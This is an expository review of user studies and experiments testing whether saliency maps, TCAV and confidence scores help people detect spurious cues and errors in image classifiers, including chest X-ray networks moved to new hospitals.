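Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of fault and asked people to judge the results. In one experiment, they put all the birds in front of sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, and its saliency maps highlighted the background. The maps were less useful for finding training pictures with the wrong label, because the maps for such a picture looked much the same whether the network had learned from the wrong label or the right one.

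In a user study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the network's predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. With the three types of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. But the testers mostly rejected the second network because they saw that its predictions were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps.

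The network that relied on backgrounds got medians of 2, 2 and 3, with a wide spread. Most testers noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might depend more on maps in fields where they can't judge the predictions themselves. This is plausible, but those people would also find it harder to tell whether a highlighted region makes sense.

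The 2022 study tested whether knowing what to look for makes a difference. The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only this planted cue, using SSIM, a similarity measure on which identical maps score 1.

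The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they also seemed to highlight it when the network ignored it. For gradient maps of hand X-rays, similarity to the ideal map, measured by SSIM, was 0.65 for the network that used the tag and 0.56 for the one that didn't. For dogs, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the false alarm was slightly stronger than the correct detection. SSIM probably accounts for some of this, because it counts two nearly blank patches as similar and the ideal map is blank almost everywhere. Birchfield's count of peaks gave no false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

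Adebayo and colleagues also looked at images without the tag, which may be all that an engineer checks if they don't suspect a fault. They compared the faulty network's maps with those of a normal network and concluded that the maps would not alert an engineer to the fault. Their figures support this less clearly. For the three methods based on ordinary gradients, the similarity between the two networks' maps was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak by their own rule of thumb. But maps can differ without pointing to the right place, and an engineer normally has no sound copy of the network for comparison.

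TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the other concepts, they could not tell the faulty network's scores from the normal one's.

Then 200 people rated dog-breed networks on the same 1-to-5 scale. The researchers warned half the groups about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad and TCAV, they tried showing people the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

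| What people saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for unknown cues. However, people without a warning gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad or TCAV and 4 with predictions alone, a statistically significant difference. The explanations apparently made people hesitate, but a median of 3 would not stop a company from releasing the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion and argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown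 cues.

### Pictures with captions

Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with saliency maps on networks whose reliance on a cue they could measure. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. With no noise, every photograph of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. With 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the right caption in 30% of the photographs. With 100% noise, every caption was random.

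To find out what each network relied on, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions. A network that had learned to read the caption should do badly on these. All four networks still recognised cabs well, so they evidently relied more on the picture, even when the captions in training had been perfectly reliable. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise in the training captions. TCAV scores for the picture were also high for cabs in every network and rose with the noise for cucumbers.

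Fifty people recruited online then tried to get the same information from saliency maps, made with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad. Each person saw four pictures at a time with their maps, all from a single network trained with either 0% or 100% noise in the captions, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, people thought the network trained on reliable captions relied mainly on the caption. For the network trained on random captions, they saw no difference in importance between the picture and the caption, although those captions carried no information about the class.

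The comparison favours TCAV in two ways. The researchers gave it the concepts "picture" and "caption" in advance, so it only had to score them, and they read the scores themselves instead of giving them to the participants. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad may also be poor choices for this task, because the sharp edges of printed letters tend to show up in such maps. Still, the participants knew they had to choose between picture and caption, and the maps hardly helped even with that choice.

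### Predicting what a network will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding by whether people could predict a network's output on new images. In each of three rounds, their 1,150 participants studied a few images with the network's predictions and, usually, saliency maps, then predicted its outputs for other images without maps. One control group saw maps that marked visually striking areas and were unrelated to the network.

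In the first of three tasks, the network separated huskies from wolves by the background. The second involved two families of leaves that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a standard ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half the pictures shown were ones it got wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

| What people saw in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
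|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Maps unrelated to the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the husky task over the three rounds. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaf task. No method helped with the fox task, which was the most like ordinary debugging.

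Colin and colleagues think the maps failed there because they show where to look but not what to look for. A highlighted background is informative when the choice is between snow and grass, which look different, but the ears of two kinds of fox look alike, so a highlighted ear leaves people guessing which detail mattered. They also found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar. With only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the other experiments, where the source tags, blue borders and white squares each occupy a separate part of the image.

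The researchers also found that scores on deletion tests did not predict which maps would help people, and the scores may have been slightly worse for the most useful maps. Deletion scores are an unreliable measure of faithfulness, so this result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

### Errors at a new hospital

Hospitals may also want to use saliency maps to check each prediction. If a map highlights something outside the chest, a doctor could take this as a warning that the diagnosis is wrong. This would be most useful when a network moves to a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied how performance varies between hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* describes a network whose AUC fell from 79% to 65% on patients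 from a country left out of its training. Its Grad-CAM maps overlapped little with the lesions, but separate experiments provided the evidence that it relied on other features of the images.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested the check on a large scale. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on 21,834 other images from the NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 findings per image, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. When a network marked a finding as present, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, so there were many errors to detect.

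The researchers scored each map by dividing the share of its total saliency that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the total saliency, the score is 1.5. They compared this score with the network's confidence, which is how far its output lay from the threshold for flagging the finding. For each measure, the table shows the probability that a correct flag scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

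| Network and signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| ViT-B/16, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |

A network's confidence is only a modest guide to its errors, but it was a better one than saliency maps in every comparison. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest map scores reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing by map score left a slightly larger share of wrong flags than keeping every flag.

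To test whether a map still adds information that confidence misses, the researchers built an error detector from the network's confidence and the agreement between its predictions for an image and its mirror image. They fitted the detector on half the NIH test patients, with and without the map score, and tested it on the other half and at the other hospitals. For DenseNet-121, adding the map score changed the result by +0.002 at the NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. For the transformer, no change exceeded 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

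The loss in Hanoi occurred because the relationship between map concentration and error reversed. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often correct. The relationship shifted in the same direction for LIME and SHAP, which were tested on smaller samples, so the reversal wasn't specific to Grad-CAM. Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi made it treat concentration as a sign of a correct flag, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

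Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from differences in which findings the network flagged at each hospital and how often its flags for each finding were wrong. The labels may also have contributed. Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong there were probably real findings. In Hanoi, five radiologists had agreed on each label.

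The maps failed as a warning, but they passed a randomisation test, which suggests they were related to the network. A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that looks like disease, and a faithful map will highlight it. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be. If the network seldom relied on anything outside the chest, there were few errors of that kind to detect with this score.

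The score is also crude and can't distinguish a tumour from a rib. On 520 findings from Stanford, the highest point of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the area outlined by radiologists 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points marked by other radiologists. A radiologist might notice more in a map than the score measures, but the study didn't have doctors read the maps. It also concerns errors in single cases, and a map that can't identify a wrong diagnosis might still reveal that a network relies on a tag in thousands of images.

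No heatmap could have shown the most serious fault in the study. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford patients with oedema above most others, but the threshold chosen on NIH data was far too high for Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a local sample of labelled images before using a network at a new hospital.
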